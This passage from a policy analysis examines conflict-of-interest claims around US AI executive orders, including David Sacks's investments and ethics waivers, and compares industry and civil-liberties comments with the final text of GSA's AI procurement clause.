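The charge about donors became a legal matter in 2025, when OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Musk. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project, asking about their funding and any links to Musk. Encode said it took no money from him and accused OpenAI of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, replied that the questions were fair because Encode had filed a brief in the case.

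A similar complaint concerns AI safety groups funded by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which would gain from rules that burdened its rivals more than itself. Moskovitz has reportedly moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle, so he would not profit personally.

The groups that commented on the GSA clause have different funding policies. Public Citizen, for example, says it takes no corporate or government money, while the Center for Democracy & Technology accepts some money from technology companies and says its positions are its own. The importance of a group's funding depends on the claim it is making. Protect Democracy's donors are irrelevant to the list of withheld framework records, because the government wrote the list, but they would matter more if the group were asking readers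 to trust its opinion of the framework.

### David Sacks's investments

The best-known conflict-of-interest reporting on the AI orders concerns David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency and helped design EO 14319. A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The government can waive this rule if it finds the interest "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the official's work. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, on the basis that he had sold or was selling most of his holdings in both.

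On 30 November 2025 The New York Times reported, from its own count of his disclosures, that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The filings listed most of those companies as ordinary software or hardware businesses and did not give the value of his remaining stakes.

The paper also looked at the Washington AI summit of July 2025, where Trump signed EO 14319. Sacks's podcast, All-In, co-hosted the summit, and the paper reported that the podcast had asked sponsors for $1 million each in return for access that included a private reception. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly stepped in to stop All-In from being the sole host.

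Sacks's spokeswoman said the claim that he had a conflict of interest was false and that he had followed the ethics rules. Sacks wrote on X that the reporters had spent five months moving from one accusation to the next as his side disproved each one, and that the anecdotes did not support the headline. He also published a letter from his lawyers. Sam Altman and other technology executives defended him in public, though they had reasons to stay on good terms with the president's AI adviser.

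The story is well documented, since anyone can repeat the count from the filings. But the figure of 449 doesn't show how much Sacks stood to gain, because it counts tiny and large stakes alike, and by 2025 nearly every software company advertised some use of AI. The paper's main examples concerned chips, cryptocurrency and the summit. A neutrality rule for chatbots has no obvious winner among hundreds of small software companies, so the reporting is weak evidence that his investments shaped EO 14319. It is better evidence that the waivers gave the public too little information to judge.

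Democrats in Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren, had already asked in September 2025 whether Sacks had exceeded the 130 days a year that his part-time status allowed. In March 2026 he said he had used up his days and would give up the adviser's post. No court or ethics office had publicly found by then that he had broken a rule. He remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Trump has since commissioned the report on AI risks from the council.

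The reporting on Musk is similarly inconclusive. NBC News reported in July 2025 that xAI was a late addition to the Pentagon's $200 million AI agreements, and Musk had held a government post until the end of May. The timing would fit favouritism, but also a company that was late to have a product worth buying.

### What the GSA comments asked for

Companies, trade associations and civil-liberties groups sent GSA more than 75 comments on the June draft of its AI clause. In *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, Robles (2026) carefully reported that the final language includes changes some industry groups had requested. Comparing the comments with the final clause shows which changes those were.

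The table draws mostly on BSA's comment and on the longest detailed comment available, from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government. Will reported Nvidia's and Palantir's requests, and FedScoop reported Jessica Tillipman's. The final wording comes mainly from Mondaq's comparison and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

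| Request | Who asked | What GSA did in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only data "directly submitted" to the model | Coalition | Covers data "submitted directly to or produced by" the model |
| Do not claim a seller's improvement that is "a general capability" | Coalition | Exempted "general capability gains" |
| Let sellers keep their own material after they modify it | BSA | Deleted the words "in its original form" |
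| Protect sellers' documentation, knowledge base articles, and service-generated and derivative data | BSA | Added a list that names all four |
| Protect records that reveal how the government works, even if only in combination | Tillipman | Added a definition that asks nearly the same questions |
| Accept security reports that sellers already file | Coalition, BSA | Accepted them for FedRAMP-authorised systems |
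| Stop requiring a report of every minor breach of the clause | Coalition | Only "material" violations count |
| Make obligations "follow the data, not the model's authorship" | Nvidia | Flow-down reaches only subcontractors that handle government data. Open-weight models still get no exception from the foreign-control terms |
| Ask for "commercially reasonable efforts" on the Unbiased AI Principles | Coalition, BSA | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy. Dropped the neutrality duty |
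| Use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones | BSA | Kept the right to run its own assessments on factors it chooses |
| Let the clause override only those commercial terms that affect data security | Coalition | Kept the general override |
| Phase the clause in | PSC | Put it into effect three weeks after issuing it |
| Withdraw the clause | Palantir | Issued it |

Sellers did best on data and intellectual property. They did worse on control, since GSA kept its override, its tests and its power to suspend. Palantir had called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for a model that someone else built, but Legal 500 notes that the final clause can still do so.

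The civil-liberties groups and the companies both objected to the Unbiased AI Principles, but for different reasons. Because their interests differ so much, self-interest is a less convincing explanation for their objections.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Some of the matches are striking because GSA used nearly the same words. Four items in BSA's request appear in the list of protected material, and the phrase about general capabilities is unusual enough to suggest that someone at GSA was working from the Coalition's comment. Tillipman's definition may be the best single example. She proposed a three-part test at GSA's listening session in July, and the final definition follows it closely. Shared wording is much better evidence of influence than a shared subject, though GSA and the commenters could all have borrowed from standard industry contracts.

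The other matches are easier to explain without any influence. In its June notice, GSA asked the public five questions, including whether the scope was still too broad and whether it had defined data ownership clearly. The text then changed most on those subjects. GSA already had doubts about them, so it might have rewritten those paragraphs whatever the comments contained.

Comments also overlap. Microsoft filed its own comment and belongs to BSA, which filed another. Microsoft also signed a July letter defending open-weight models, along with Nvidia, Palantir, Google, OpenAI and more than 200 other companies. Five submissions that make the same point may represent one campaign, and if GSA makes the change they requested, nobody can tell which of the five persuaded it. An association that asks for dozens of changes will see some of them happen by chance, and its press release will probably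 leave out the requests that failed.

The neutrality duty is the best reason for caution. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, filed in the spring, had already raised the principles as a concern. GSA nevertheless tightened the duty in June and removed it only after a second round of objections. Similar complaints from the same people led to opposite results, so something besides the comments must have mattered, perhaps the listening session, private lobbying, advice from OMB or a change of mind among GSA's own staff.

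The spring comments may have had more effect on refusals. The Coalition warned that all modern models have guardrails against harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons, and that sellers would have to remove them if GSA counted them as "discretionary policies". The Coalition asked GSA to exempt legal, security and essential safety safeguards. By June GSA had dropped the ban on refusals altogether, which was more than the Coalition had requested. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits was in the news at the same time, and could also have made GSA wary.

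GSA itself has credited the comments, with a spokesperson saying the agency was "thoughtfully integrating stakeholder feedback". But agencies like to appear responsive, and GSA has not said which comment led to which change, so the statement doesn't settle whether the comments caused the changes. Formal rulemaking could settle it, because agencies normally publish a discussion of the comments with a final rule. Until then, the best evidence would be GSA's internal notes on the comments, although officials could try to withhold them as advice given before a decision.

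### Who found what, and who missed it

The trade press was the first to report the binding language. DefenseScoop reported on the Pentagon's templates, and Will compared the final GSA clause with the June draft within three days of the final clause's release. She noticed that it widened the power to suspend a model, which matters more to a developer than most of the changes that sellers celebrated. But her report left out OMB's memorandum, so a reader could easily have concluded that federal purchasing no longer required neutrality, less than three weeks before the Pentagon's templates arrived.

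National outlets had the staff for reporting that takes longer. ProPublica obtained the internal FedRAMP memos, and The New York Times measured Grok's political shift and examined Sacks's filings. National outlets were less reliable on the text of the rules. The Washington Examiner described OMB's optional bias tests as a general requirement, and Axios repeated Public Citizen's wrong order number, which an editor could have quickly checked in the Federal Register.

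Advocacy groups rarely found the facts first. Public Citizen contributed on Grok by asking which rule the facts broke, and it kept asking for a year, but it missed M-26-04, the memorandum that would have helped it most. Protect Democracy did produce new information, because only its lawsuit forced the government to list the 30 records on pre-release reviews. Reporters then had dates and message counts, where before they had only unnamed sources.

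None of the three appears to have published a signed language-model contract, which would show whether the neutrality wording was included. Reporters can describe a template the day it leaks, but getting a signed contract takes a records request, a willing official or a lawsuit.
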